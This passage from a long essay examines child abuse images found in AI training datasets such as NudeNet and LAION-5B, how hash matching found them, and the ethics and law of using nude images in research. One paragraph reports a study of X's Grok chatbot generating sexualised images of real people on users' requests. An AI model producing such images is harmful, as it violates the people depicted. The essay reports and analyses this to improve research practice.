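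The Centre also found more than 250 academic works that cited NudeNet, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. It reviewed 50 of these and found that 13 had used the dataset and 29 the classifier. The 50 were not necessarily typical, so these figures can't be reliably scaled up to the full set. Still, the classifier, which is unaffected by taking down the dataset, seems to have been used more widely than the images.

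The investigation followed a tip from Mark Russo, an independent developer, and none of these academic users seems to have prompted it. Russo wanted to test a nudity detector that runs on a user's own device. According to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*, he unzipped NudeNet into his Google Drive, and on 31 July 2025 Google suspended his account, including fourteen years of email and the services that ran his apps. Google rejected two appeals. Russo reported the dataset to the Centre and to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives such reports in the US. Google reinstated him only after the journalist asked about the case, and admitted that its review should have recognised that the upload was not malicious.

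### How hash matching works

The Centre found the images through image matching and manual review. Image matching uses hashes, or fingerprints, which child protection organisations compute from pictures their analysts have judged abusive. Others can then search for copies without keeping or looking at the originals.

A cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-1, depends on every bit of the file. Identical files give identical hashes, but saving a picture again at slightly lower quality changes the hash completely. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, depends on what the picture looks like. Roughly, PhotoDNA shrinks the picture, removes the colour, measures how brightness changes across a grid and stores the measurements. A resized copy gives almost the same measurements, so the program reports a match when two sets are close enough.

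Someone has to decide how close a match must be to count, and a loose threshold produces many false positives. In 2025, Amazon scanned billions of publicly available items before training its models and flagged 1,098,047 as possible CSAM. Human reviewers confirmed 4,376 and judged the other 99.6% to be false positives. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that Amazon deliberately set an over-inclusive threshold to avoid missing anything. This is sensible for cleaning a dataset, since losing a million harmless images out of billions matters little, but it is a worse choice for reporting because Amazon sent every flagged item to NCMEC, including the false positives.

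Hash matching finds only copies of images that an analyst has already seen and listed. It would miss, for example, a photograph that a teenager sent to a partner last month and the partner then posted. The Centre states that it did not search NudeNet for abuse images previously unknown to it, so 680 is best treated as a minimum. However, the figure includes suspected images, a few of which may turn out to show adults. The about 120 images of known victims are the most certain part of the count.

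Even the minimum, 680 abusive images out of 700,000, is a high proportion for anyone who uses part of the collection. The proportion *p* is about 0.00097, or roughly 1 in 1,000, and the chance that a random sample of *n* images contains at least one abusive image is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Images sampled | Chance of at least one of the 680 | Chance of at least one of the 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 2% |
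| 1,000 | 62% | 16% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 58% |

A team that took a test set of 1,000 pictures from NudeNet was therefore more likely than not to have an illegal image on its computers. Maiberg (2025) points out in *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images* that such users could not have known this unless they looked for the images, though having them would technically be a crime.

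### The LAION-5B investigation

Researchers had some warning, because David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported child abuse images in LAION-5B in December 2023, nearly two years before the NudeNet announcement. LAION-5B is a collection of 5.85 billion image links, and UnsafeBench took its real photographs from it.

People had suspected for a while that LAION-5B contained links to child abuse images. A LAION engineer wrote in a 2021 chat that the team had tried to remove such links but that there was "no guarantee all of them are out", according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023). In August 2022 someone reported an entry whose text seemed to relate to paedophilia to Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models. An engineer who had worked on LAION-5B answered seven months later. When the AI researcher Alex Champandard raised the matter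 publicly, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist replied that people had spent a lot of time and energy looking for CSAM and had found none. This was weak evidence that the dataset contained none, because most people cannot lawfully search for such images, and those without access to hash lists had few other ways to check.

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) combined several methods, which Thiel explained in an interview with Hendrix, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023). The team began with the images that LAION's classifier had rated most likely to be unsafe. They sent the links to the PhotoDNA service, which fetched and checked each image so that the researchers never had to download it. They then sent the matches to the Canadian Centre, whose analysts are allowed to view such material, for confirmation.

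Thiel then used the confirmed images to look for others. LAION-5B comes with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each picture's content, and similar pictures have similar numbers. Thiel searched for the nearest neighbours of each confirmed image and ran those through PhotoDNA as well. In one segment of the dataset, 27 matches led to 2,773 results, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. To look for images that weren't on any list, the team used a classifier built by Thorn, a child safety nonprofit, and sent the classifier's top results to the Centre. They also compared the cryptographic hashes in LAION's metadata with a list from NCMEC.

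The team found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside parties validated 1,008. The report calls this "inherently a significant undercount", partly because hash lists are incomplete and images disappear from the web. About 30% of the links the team checked were already dead, but earlier users may have downloaded the images and trained models on them. Thiel told Hendrix his "gut feeling" was that the true number was two to five times what the team had found.

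The 3,226 images found in LAION-5B are about one in every 1.8 million, and the rate in NudeNet was more than 1,700 times higher. The two counts used different methods, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. The more likely reason is that LAION-5B samples the whole web, while NudeNet's makers looked for nudity, partly on sites where people upload pictures of others without proof of age or consent. Safety researchers who search a general dataset for sexual images create some of the same risk, because they search the part where abuse images are concentrated. The overwhelming majority of the matches in LAION-5B scored above 0.99 on LAION's classifier, which gives scores from 0 to 1.

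### The withdrawal and repair of LAION-5B

LAION took its datasets down on 19 December 2023, the day before the report was published. It complained that it had learned of the findings only a day earlier, from a journalist, although Stanford had known about them for weeks or months. The complaint has some merit, because security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the maker before they publish. But earlier notice would not have let LAION recall the copies that others held.

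Publishing the dataset with the bad links deleted would have let anyone with the old version compare the two and get a list of addresses of abuse images. Thiel told Hendrix that this problem had made him less hopeful about cleaning the dataset, and told 404 Media that the LAION datasets "kind of just need to be scratched".

LAION (2024), in *Releasing Re-LAION-5B*, solved this by removing millions of harmless links along with the illegal ones. It deleted 2,236 links that matched hash lists. It also deleted every image that both scored above 0.95 on its classifier and triggered a keyword filter, about 65 million in all. A second, safer version leaves out 176 million. Holders of old copies can delete whatever is missing from the new version, but comparing the two doesn't reveal which of the missing links are illegal. LAION released both versions through gated access, with 5.5 billion links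 in total.

LAION did the matching without opening any link. In early 2023, after a study of dataset tampering, it had computed cryptographic hashes of the images to keep anyone from slipping false samples into the collection. It compared these hashes with lists from the Canadian Centre, the Internet Watch Foundation (a British hotline) and Thiel.

| Source of hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
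|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All, without duplicates | | 2,236 |

LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on links to potential CSAM known to its two partner organisations, and says this refutes claims of many thousands. The bound may be nearly right if "known" means that the exact file is on a list, but it doesn't refute those claims. The two hotlines' 16 million hashes produced at most 1,147 of the matches, so at least 1,089 came only from Thiel's much shorter list, which came from a search of this dataset using methods that can catch altered copies and new images. With the hotlines' lists alone, LAION would have missed nearly half of the links it eventually removed, and nobody knows how many all three lists missed.

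LAION also argues that, since Stanford validated 1,008 links as live, the other 1,228 are very likely dead. But the 1,008 were only the images that an outside party had confirmed, and other links may still have worked. A dead link also doesn't help a victim whose picture people downloaded while the link was live.

The mass deletion is probably the more effective part of the repair because it does not depend on a list. It should have removed many unlisted abuse images along with the listed ones, and many stolen intimate pictures of adults. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel commended LAION for significant improvements.

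### Copies and trained models

Academic Torrents took NudeNet down after the Centre sent a removal notice. The Centre says only that the identified images are no longer available from that service. Torrent users download files from one another, so anyone who still has the dataset can go on sharing it. Nobody seems to have released a cleaned version, and a researcher with an old copy has no comparison like LAION's to work from.

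What appeared to be a full copy of LAION-5B also remained online after LAION had removed its own. In *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), Thorn describes finding it on Hugging Face under another user's account. Hugging Face disabled access once Thorn reported it.

Models have been harder to withdraw than datasets. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator trained on part of LAION-5B, stayed on Hugging Face until late August 2024. In the month before its removal, users downloaded it more than six million times, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Runway, which had released it, called the removal a "planned deprecation" of unmaintained research models. The model and hundreds of derivatives remained on another site, Civitai, which said it would act only on evidence of misuse.

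NudeNet's detector, a version that draws boxes around parts of the body, was still available in 2026. In *Lightweight Nudity Detection*, the package's documentation, Bedapudi calls it the best open-source option for detecting nudity and asks for help maintaining it. The latest release dates from July 2024, before the Centre's findings. The documentation lists the networks the current models are based on and the image sizes used in training, but not the training images. It therefore isn't clear whether the current detector, which Bedapudi rebuilt in 2023, was trained on any of the 2019 collection.

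### Should a tainted classifier stay in use?

The dispute so far has mostly been about image generators. Thorn wants platforms to remove models trained on CSAM and restore only versions rebuilt without it. One of its two main reasons is that the images shaped the model, so everything the model produces derives partly from children's abuse. The other is that offenders use Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make new abuse images, sometimes after training it further on pictures of a particular victim.

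One of these reasons can apply without the other. Thorn explains that a generator may produce abuse images because it was trained on some, or because it was trained on adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children and can combine the two. Removing every abuse image from the training data would deal with the taint of training on them, but the generator might still be able to produce them.

Unlike an image generator, a nudity classifier returns a label or a box, so an offender can't use it to make pictures, and Thorn's argument about new abuse images doesn't apply. The objection to training on abuse images still does. An essay in IEEE Spectrum by the AI policy specialists David Evan Harris and David Willner takes the strictest view, that even harmless use of a model trained on LAION-5B "inherently revictimizes" the children in its data. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who developed PhotoDNA,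 is nearly as strict about NudeNet. He told Maiberg that the victims had almost certainly not consented to their images being distributed or used in training, and that noble ends "don't justify the means in this case".

Farid is right about the collection and distribution of the images. It is less obvious that running a finished filter wrongs the victim again each time, because the filter doesn't show the picture to anyone or help anyone find it, and it may be used to keep similar pictures from spreading. Some survivors may well still feel violated by it. None of the parties to the dispute seems to have asked survivors about filters in particular, and their answers should matter a great deal.

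There is also evidence that such tools protect children. Thiel's investigation started from the scores of LAION's own nudity classifier, and would have taken much longer without them. If every project that relies on NudeNet had to stop using it, some would use a worse filter or none at all.

But this supports keeping a nudity classifier in use, not necessarily this one. The 680 images make up about 0.1% of the collection, so a classifier retrained without them should perform almost exactly as well. There is also little reason to think they helped it recognise abuse, because NudeNet's classes concern nudity, and a picture of a child would have been treated like any other nude image. The default model is small enough to come bundled with the software, so retraining it should take fairly little compute. A developer who says that the tool is too useful to give up therefore has good reason to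 retrain it rather than leave it as it is.

The practical obstacle to retraining is getting clean data, because anyone who starts from the old collection has to hold the illegal files while screening it. The Centre could help by supplying hashes of the images it found, mixed with hashes of many harmless images from the same dataset, so that holders could delete all the matches without learning which were illegal. LAION used this method on a larger scale. The remaining dataset would still contain any abuse images the Centre did not know about, as well as hundreds of thousands of pictures of adults who probably never agreed to their collection or use.

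The best course seems to be to retrain on screened data, publish the new model, and withdraw the old one after giving users a fixed period to switch. If the developer can't establish which images the current model was trained on, it is safest to assume they included the contaminated ones. Leaving the old model up indefinitely would also weaken the incentive to check data. The US Federal Trade Commission has made a similar point by requiring companies to delete models built on improperly obtained data, a remedy known as "algorithm disgorgement". 404 Media counted five such cases by the end of 2023. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection does not ask developers to withdraw classifiers trained on NudeNet.

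### The Centre's proposals and small laboratories

The Centre wants distributors and users of datasets to take appropriate steps to make sure the datasets contain no abuse images, if necessary with help from organisations that can verify the images. Computing is not the difficulty for a small laboratory. Thiel recalled that PhotoDNA accepts about five queries a second by default. At that rate, checking all of LAION-5B would take 37 years, but NudeNet would take about 39 hours and a benchmark of 10,000 images about half an hour.

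Getting access to detection tools and hash lists is harder. Thiel's team already had PhotoDNA, and got a hash list from NCMEC and confirmation from the Centre. LAION had an existing partnership with the Internet Watch Foundation. A university group could probably arrange something similar, given time and a sponsor inside the institution, but a developer working alone may not be able to. Russo learned that NudeNet contained abuse images only when Google's scanner detected them.

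LAION-5B consists of links, so a laboratory can have a service check each picture before anyone downloads it. NudeNet came as image files, so users had to possess the images before they could check them. For datasets distributed as files, the duty to check should fall mainly on the distributor, because one scan can cover every user. The distributor would have to repeat the scan for as long as the files stay up, since analysts keep adding to the lists of known abuse images and a dataset that passed in 2019 might fail today.

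A laboratory that gets a match should not open the image to check it. It can remove the image and report it, and if the match is wrong, the dataset loses only one image. The laboratory should keep the web address, which even a small team can store in a spreadsheet, because a report without one is of little use. Amazon did not keep the addresses, and Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* reports its explanation that it had warned NCMEC from the start that it would lack the information to make its reports actionable.

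The Centre's second proposal is that distributors of datasets and models should give users a way to report illegal content. Any laboratory can do this with an email address, but somebody has to read the reports, as the LAION-5B case shows.

The Centre's third proposal is that research ethics boards examine AI projects closely, ask where the data come from, and require reasonable steps to keep out abuse images and protect children's privacy. A researcher can answer those questions in a page. But many projects never reach a board, because American rules exempt much research on public data and independent developers usually have no board at all. Boards would also need to ask about borrowed tools, since more of the works the Centre reviewed had used NudeNet's classifier than its images. The fourth proposal is for new laws on the ethical development and use of AI, which are a matter for governments,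 and the Centre gives no details.

A laboratory that can't get its images screened can choose not to collect them. Kathryn Seigfried-Spellar, a forensic researcher at Purdue University, studies hands and knuckles because they often appear in abuse images and can identify people as well as faces can. She told 404 Media that sexual forums on Reddit would supply plenty of pictures and that the site requires users to be over 18. But she said she won't scrape them because she can't verify the posters' ages.

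## A review of 153 papers that used nude images

Few researchers who build nudity detectors seem to have hesitated over scraping as Seigfried-Spellar did. In *Stop the Nonconsensual Use of Nude Images in Research*, Cintaqia, Arya and colleagues (2025) reviewed 153 computer science papers that used real nude images and found none that discussed the lack of consent from the people shown. They published the review as a two-page abstract at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, and made the same argument in a position paper at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences.

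The team found the papers by keyword. A 2024 slide deck by the same group, McDonald, Qin and colleagues' *(Mis)use of Nude Images in Research*, lists six searches, from "pornographic images" combined with "machine learning" (899 results) to "NudeNet" (76). The searches returned 2,048 results in total, and at the time of the deck the group was working with 364 papers. The final review included only papers from computer science venues that used datasets containing real, not generated, nude images. Team members read each paper against a list of questions, which covered quantities, such as the number of nude images collected, and how the researchers framed their work and handled the images.

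More than half of the papers, including some at leading venues, printed nude images as examples, sometimes with the faces uncovered. Almost two-thirds (about 100 papers) built a new dataset, and a fifth of those named no source. Others drew on Reddit, Google, 4chan or "public social networks", where people often post intimate pictures of someone else. Five papers released their datasets publicly.

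Cintaqia and colleagues also found researchers who had sought out abusive material. Some had collected pictures from now-banned Reddit forums for rape role-play and similar themes. Role-play can be consensual, but someone scraping the pictures can't tell which ones show consensual role-play. One paper described its images as coming from "hidden or self cameras". A few researchers used search terms such as "girls, boys, teenager" alongside sexual keywords, which could easily have returned images of minors.

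About a quarter of the papers described a need for manual labelling, in some cases of specific sexual acts or the exact position of genitals. These papers were vague about who did the labelling and didn't explain how researchers kept outside annotators from sharing the images. Most papers didn't mention protection against leaks or a plan to delete the images. The reviewers saw virtually no difference between how researchers treated nude images and any other dataset.

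People may have consented even if a paper doesn't mention it, but a team that scraped Reddit almost certainly didn't ask. It is less clear how well the figures describe current practice. Researchers have worked on nudity detection for decades, as Arya, Cintaqia and colleagues note in *(Mis)use of nude images in machine learning research*, a workshop abstract from an earlier stage of the project, and percentages calculated across all the papers don't show whether practices have improved.

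Far more papers print nude images than release them in a dataset. Each paper prints only a few pictures, but publishers keep papers permanently and other sites copy them. A woman may well find it harder to get her photograph removed from a conference paper than from a forum.

### Earlier warnings

Outsiders had already noticed the problem. In 2018, a blogger looked through a set of images for testing nudity detectors and thought some were stolen selfies (*Nudity detection in AI*). The blogger asked whether the people pictured knew about this use and whether they could withdraw.

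Prabhu and Birhane made the first careful count in 2020, in a census of ImageNet, a general collection used to train many image classifiers. They examined the version from a 2012 competition, which has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Using face-analysis models, they detected people in 83,436 images and estimated the number of people at between 101,070 and 132,201. They also used a model to score every image for sexual content, then averaged the scores by class and identified five classes for further checking: bikinis, two kinds of swimsuit, miniskirts and bras.

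They used these scores and estimates of age and gender to guide a search by hand. They found about 62 images, including upskirt photographs, voyeuristic pictures from beaches, exposed genitals and pornography. This is roughly one image in 20,000, in a collection not built to study nudity. A search limited to the most likely classes would have missed others.

Prabhu and Birhane then ran pictures through commercial face-search engines and easily identified people in them. Most were women, and they included teachers, medical professionals and professors. The researchers alerted ImageNet's curators but published no details, for fear of drawing attention to the images. Cintaqia and colleagues took a similar precaution by linking only to the well-known datasets they found, such as NudeNet.

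### The argument that researchers commit abuse

Cintaqia and colleagues consider these practices abusive, not just careless. One heading in their abstract reads "Researchers engage in IBSA" (image-based sexual abuse). In the slightly milder NeurIPS version, they write that distribution by researchers "perpetuates" such abuse. Their argument has three premises.

1. Sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent is image-based sexual abuse.
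2. Researchers share intimate images when they print them in papers, send them to annotators or release them in datasets.
3. The people in these images have not consented to that sharing.

It follows that the sharing is image-based sexual abuse, whatever the researchers meant by it.

The first premise follows from the usual definition of image-based sexual abuse, which does not depend on motive. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), a multinational study of victims, also uses this definition. A victim's main difficulty is usually stopping the picture from spreading, and a copy made with good intentions still spreads it, so the definition is reasonable even though some researchers will object that "abuse" implies malice.

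The second premise is hard to deny for printing and public release. Whether it holds for annotation depends on who does the labelling. A researcher might label the pictures alone, without sharing them, or upload them to a crowdsourcing site where strangers see them.

Most disagreement will be about the third. Cintaqia and colleagues argue that it doesn't matter whether someone posted the image willingly, because that person didn't know about the research use or agree to it. This argument is more convincing for some images than for others.

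All three premises hold when a hacker takes a photograph from a woman's phone and posts it on a forum, and a researcher then prints it in a paper. The researcher can't justify printing it by saying that thousands of people had already seen it, because the woman didn't agree to those viewings either.

Suppose a studio threatens a performer into a scene and sells the pictures. A researcher buys a licence and may even see proof of age and a signed release. The third premise still holds, since agreement under threat isn't consent, but nothing in the paperwork would reveal the threat. The researcher may not deserve blame, but the performer is still harmed. Buying from a commercial site therefore doesn't establish consent, and somebody would have to ask the performer without the studio present.

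The argument is weakest for a performer who posts her own pictures publicly. She chose to show them to strangers, so calling a researcher's copy sexual abuse seems a stretch. It would be closer to abuse if she had sold the pictures only to subscribers and the dataset gave them to everyone. A decent researcher would still ask first, because she may fairly object to someone using her pictures without payment, printing them under the label "pornographic", or keeping them after she has left the business and deleted her account.

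A scraper usually can't tell these pictures apart, so much of the argument still holds. If one picture in a hundred is stolen, releasing a collection of 10,000 distributes 100 stolen pictures, even if willing performers posted all the others. The argument therefore works even if the third premise isn't true of every image, as long as the researcher has no way to remove the images for which it is true.

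Cintaqia and colleagues also object to collecting the images, even when nobody shares them. That objection needs a separate argument, because the usual definition of the abuse covers creating, taking and sharing pictures, but not saving them to a private disk. They call scraping a violation of fundamental rights. It may well be one, but it's a different wrong from distribution and probably a smaller one.

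### The case for using the images anyway

This research may also help the people it wrongs. Platforms need detectors to find intimate images before they spread, and detectors trained on realistic pictures will presumably catch more.

Asking everyone for permission is often impossible because scraped pictures rarely come with names, and tracing people through face search would expose them to the danger that Prabhu and Birhane described. Volunteers are not an obvious substitute, because they would probably send posed, well-lit pictures, while abuse images include blurred frames from hidden cameras and screenshots of video calls. In UnsafeBench, classifiers did worse on the kind of image that was missing from their training data.

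Other scientists must also be able to check the results. If every laboratory reports scores on its own secret collection, nobody can tell which method works best. And when a picture has been on a popular forum for years, one more copy on a university server adds very little harm.

Together these points make a good case for letting a few teams keep small, locked collections that include some real abuse images, to build tools that victims would use. They don't justify printing the images, because showing readers an example doesn't improve a detector. They also don't justify public release, since outsiders can have their models tested on a locked collection. Some people can't be found later to ask for their consent, which is mainly a reason to collect images from people who can be asked beforehand.

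The benefit to victims also needs checking, because a nudity detector can't determine whether the person agreed to the picture. A platform that blocks everything the detector flags will remove performers' own posts along with stolen photographs.

Better detection doesn't always help victims, either. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes an earlier audit of X in which researchers reported sexual images through the site's channel for non-consensual nudity. X removed none of them within three weeks, but it quickly removed images reported for copyright infringement. The researchers had told X exactly where the images were, so a better classifier would have made no difference. The audit also suggests that copyright can currently protect a victim better than her rights as the person pictured, at least if she took the picture herself.

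Research priorities are a further reason for doubt. An ICML position paper, *Position: AI/ML Deepfake Research is Misaligned with AI Generated Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery*, finds that the technical remedies proposed in highly cited deepfake work almost entirely fail to address sexual images made without consent. Most of that work tries to help viewers tell real media from fake. A team that cites victims' interests should be able to say which victims its tool would help, and how.

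### Laws on intimate images

In the United States, researchers could be sued under *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, a federal statute enacted in 2022. It lets an identifiable person sue anyone who discloses an intimate image of them while knowing that they had not consented, or recklessly disregarding whether they had. A plaintiff can claim actual damages or a fixed $150,000, plus legal costs. "Disclose" includes transferring an image or making it accessible, so giving images to a labelling company might count as disclosure, as well as printing them.

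The results under the statute are much the same as under the moral argument for the three pictures above. The owner of the stolen photograph can sue. The performer who sold her own pictures usually couldn't, because the statute generally excludes commercial pornography. The coerced performer could, because that exclusion doesn't cover pornography produced by force, fraud, misrepresentation or coercion. Agreeing to the making of an image, or sending it to somebody, doesn't count as agreeing to its distribution.

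The statute has exceptions for medical education, legal proceedings, reporting unlawful content and matters of public interest, but no general exception for research. A researcher could argue that a safety study serves the public interest. That argument seems more plausible for the study as a whole than for showing an uncovered face in one of its figures.

Criminal law is more lenient towards science. The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable adult online if four conditions hold:

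- The publisher knew, or should have known, that the person could reasonably expect privacy when the image was made or obtained.
- The person did not voluntarily expose what it shows in a public or commercial setting.
- It is not a matter of public concern.
- The publication is meant to cause harm or does cause it, and harm to reputation or mental health is enough.

The maximum sentence is two years, but the crime doesn't cover disclosures made "reasonably and in good faith" for a legitimate scientific purpose. Most researchers would probably come within this exception, though printing an image of a recognisable woman when a drawing would have done may not count as reasonable. The law on performers is also less settled than the statute's wording suggests. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), a post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, calls the scope of the exemption for consensual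 pornography "far from clear".

The Act's takedown rules may matter more for datasets. Since May 2026, sites that mainly host material from their users must have a process for removal requests and take down a non-consensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. This part of the Act has no exception for science, and the Federal Trade Commission can enforce it against nonprofits. The rules might well cover a site where anyone can upload a dataset, but probably not a publisher that selects its own papers. The same picture could therefore be easier to remove from a dataset than from the paper about it.

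In England and Wales, the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, as in force in April 2024, makes it an offence to intentionally share an intimate photograph of someone who doesn't consent, unless the sharer reasonably believes that they do. Whether that belief is reasonable depends partly on what the sharer did to find out, and people who scrape images normally don't check. The offence no longer requires an intention to cause distress, as the barristers' chambers 5KBW explain, so a researcher's good motives don't avoid liability by themselves. They may support a claim of reasonable excuse, which Solicitors Journal's *Insufficient protection for victims of 'deepfake' media* describes as a limit on the offence. The *Online Safety Act 2023* exempts some pictures taken in public places, but only where the person had no reasonable expectation of privacy, so the exemption shouldn't cover most upskirt images.

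Laws on fake intimate images may apply to researchers who test "nudifying" software, which turns a picture of a clothed person into a nude. English law now also covers creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to, according to Richard Nelson LLP's *Sharing images without consent*. The U.S. Senate has passed a bill that would extend the right to sue to cover such fakes.

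All these laws concern identifiable people or images that seem to show a particular person, and the American ones treat a tattoo or birthmark, like a face, as a way to identify someone. Covering faces therefore reduces a researcher's legal risk but does not remove it.

### Interim rules and two studies from 2026

The reviewers' position has hardened. In their 2024 slides, McDonald and colleagues wrote that "There is not a better solution right now", but that researchers could do the work more carefully, and they gave five rules.

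1. Acknowledge in the paper that the data are sensitive and could do harm.
2. Don't print examples. If readers need one, use an illustration or a description.
3. Don't redistribute the dataset.
4. Set rules for storage, deletion and access, and publish them.
5. Consider whether the work is necessary. A team that only needs to detect nudity can use a classifier that already exists.

The slides allow for researchers to go on using scraped images for now, while the 2025 paper, whose title begins with "Stop", calls for an end to the practice. The first three rules add almost no burden to a project, except that the third makes work harder to reproduce. Following the fifth rule can still mean relying on scraped images, because existing classifiers are usually trained on images that someone else scraped. In 2024 many people would have chosen NudeNet, as no one had yet reported the abuse images in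 its training collection.

Cintaqia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they were notifying publishers, including the computing societies IEEE and ACM, and the sites that host the datasets. They want the uncensored nudes and known abuse images removed from research archives. NeurIPS accepted their position paper and included it in a panel, which helps the argument spread but doesn't oblige anyone to act. Publicity can have quicker effects. The makers of 80 Million Tiny Images, another dataset that Prabhu and Birhane criticised, withdrew it after the press covered the pair's preprint.

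Fontana and colleagues had to handle this kind of material when they studied how people on X used its chatbot Grok to make sexualised pictures of real people. From about two million public conversations in February and March 2026, they selected those in which Grok had produced an image, and could analyse 50,041 of them. An open model, Qwen3.5, flagged 2,643 of these, and a human check confirmed 1,526.

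Their precautions match most of the interim rules. An ethics board approved the study. The team ran the model on its own computers, so no outside company received the pictures. They replaced user names before storing the data, did not share the data, and published no images. Only one person checked the 2,643 flagged conversations, to limit exposure to disturbing material, and this also meant that fewer people looked at the victims. Using a single checker makes the labels less reliable, since three annotators who labelled a sample of 200 had sometimes disagreed about what was intimate or whether a picture showed a real person.

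The researchers excluded 1,436 conversations because the images were no longer on X when the model tried to fetch them. Users or moderators had probably deleted some of these images. VLSU's datasheet, by contrast, refers people using the dataset to the Web Archive for missing images.

The ethics section gives no deletion date and describes no screening for images of minors, although earlier reports on Grok had found such images. Replacing user names mainly protects the people who made the requests. The paper also includes a chart naming the public figures whom users targeted most often. The names support the finding that the abuse crosses borders, but listing only professions and countries would have supported it nearly as well.

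Fontana and colleagues could not check consent. They sorted the requests by wording and found 57 in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture and 1,469 about someone else, but they point out that neither wording proves anything. The conference's checklist includes a question about whether authors discussed how they obtained consent from the people whose data they use, and the team answered "NA". The question appears under a heading about using or releasing datasets, so they may have thought it didn't apply to a study that released none. An easy first step for conferences would be to require a sentence of explanation in place of "NA" whenever a study involves intimate images.

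Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, took a similar approach to nudified pictures on 4chan and kept all the data within the research team. Studies like these need the real images because they measure abuse that has happened. A study that tests a defence can use other images. Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026), in *BODYBENCH*, tested whether invisible changes to a photograph can stop software from undressing the person in it. They cite Cintaqia and colleagues' review and limit their own methods in light of the field's history. They generated 648 pictures of clothed adults who don't exist, and ruled out real photographs even with informed consent, because the procedure could still harm the person shown.

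That last step is debatable, because an adult who understands the risk might reasonably agree to it, and a flat refusal takes that decision away from them. But synthetic people were good enough for this test, so the researchers had little reason to put anyone at risk. They still relied to some extent on the older collections, since they measured nudity in the results partly with NudeNet's detector.

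### A data trust for nude images

Cintaqia and colleagues accept that some tasks may need real nude images. For these they propose a "participatorily-governed data trust" of pictures that people contribute for research, with ongoing, informed consent. In a data trust, trustees hold data for the people who supplied it, decide who may use it, and owe their loyalty to the suppliers. The abstract doesn't specify how this trust would work, but its stated aims limit how the trust could be designed.

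Participatory governance would give contributors a real share in decisions about which projects get access. *Pioneering a Trusted Data Intermediary for AI Model Training* describes a similar attempt, a trust for recordings by choirs in the UK, with a legal framework and a paid data steward to help the singers take part in decisions. It reports difficulties with both collective decision-making and the law. Nude images would be even harder to govern this way, because singers in a choir know one another, while contributors of nudes may want to stay anonymous even to the other contributors. Contributors could vote under pseudonyms and elect some of the trustees, and organisations of performers and abuse survivors could appoint others.

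The researchers behind the proposal have some of the necessary contacts. For *Did They F\*\*\*ing Consent to That?*, Qin, Hamilton and colleagues interviewed people who share intimate pictures by choice, and two of the co-authors came from the European Sex Workers Rights Alliance. The paper reports that as many as eight in ten adults share such content. Most presumably wouldn't send it to a laboratory, but a trust would need only a small fraction of them to contribute.

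Ongoing consent means that contributors can change their minds, which is feasible only if the images never leave the trust. Researchers would send in their models, and the trust would run them on its own computers and return only the scores. When someone withdraws, the trust would delete their pictures. Scores from before and after the withdrawal would no longer be exactly comparable, so the trust would have to number each version of the image set and rerun a few standard models on it.

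Withdrawing a picture works much less well once a model has trained on it, because deleting the file doesn't delete what the model learned. "Machine unlearning" methods try to remove the influence of particular data from a finished model. The panel described in NeurIPS's *Responsible AI Research & Unlearning* included the nude-image paper and two papers on unlearning, one of which argues that unlearning doesn't do what lawmakers expect of it. A trust could promise to retrain its models at fixed intervals without the withdrawn pictures, and tell contributors plainly that copies of older models may survive. Or it could allow the pictures to be used only for testing, which would make consent almost fully revocable and still meet the need for which the case for real images is stronger.

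Money and security would be constant problems. Prabhu and Birhane suggested replacing ImageNet's worst pictures with ones whose subjects had consented and been paid, but worried that only rich institutions could afford such datasets and that most participants would be poor. A shared trust would spread the cost, but it would do little to keep the burden from falling mostly on poor people, and not paying them would hardly be fairer. A central store of nude photographs would also attract thieves and blackmailers, so the trust would have to keep contributors' names and consent forms well away from the images.

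The largest scientific drawback of a trust is that its collection would have gaps. It would have few pictures from people whose families or employers would punish them for taking part, none of anyone under 18, and no genuine hidden-camera or coerced images. Consenting adults could stage some of these using poor light, odd angles and cheap cameras, and researchers who already work with paid participants have some experience directing what people photograph.

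Platforms could measure how much the remaining gap matters. They already receive intimate images from victims who want them removed. A platform could ask those victims, separately from the removal request and without pressure, whether it may use their images for testing before deleting them. It could then run a classifier built on the trust's pictures and publish only the scores. If the classifier did about as well on the victims' images as on the volunteers', there would be little reason left to scrape. If it did much worse on a particular kind of image, such as hidden-camera pictures, the trust would know what to stage next.

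## Personal data in CommonPool and the risk of re-identification

Researchers usually don't know who the people in scraped pictures are, but someone else may be able to find out. Identifying a person in a supposedly anonymous image is called re-identification. Web images often come with clues, such as a name in the caption, a link to the original page or the coordinates of a house. The most detailed count of such clues is for CommonPool, a collection far larger than any safety dataset.

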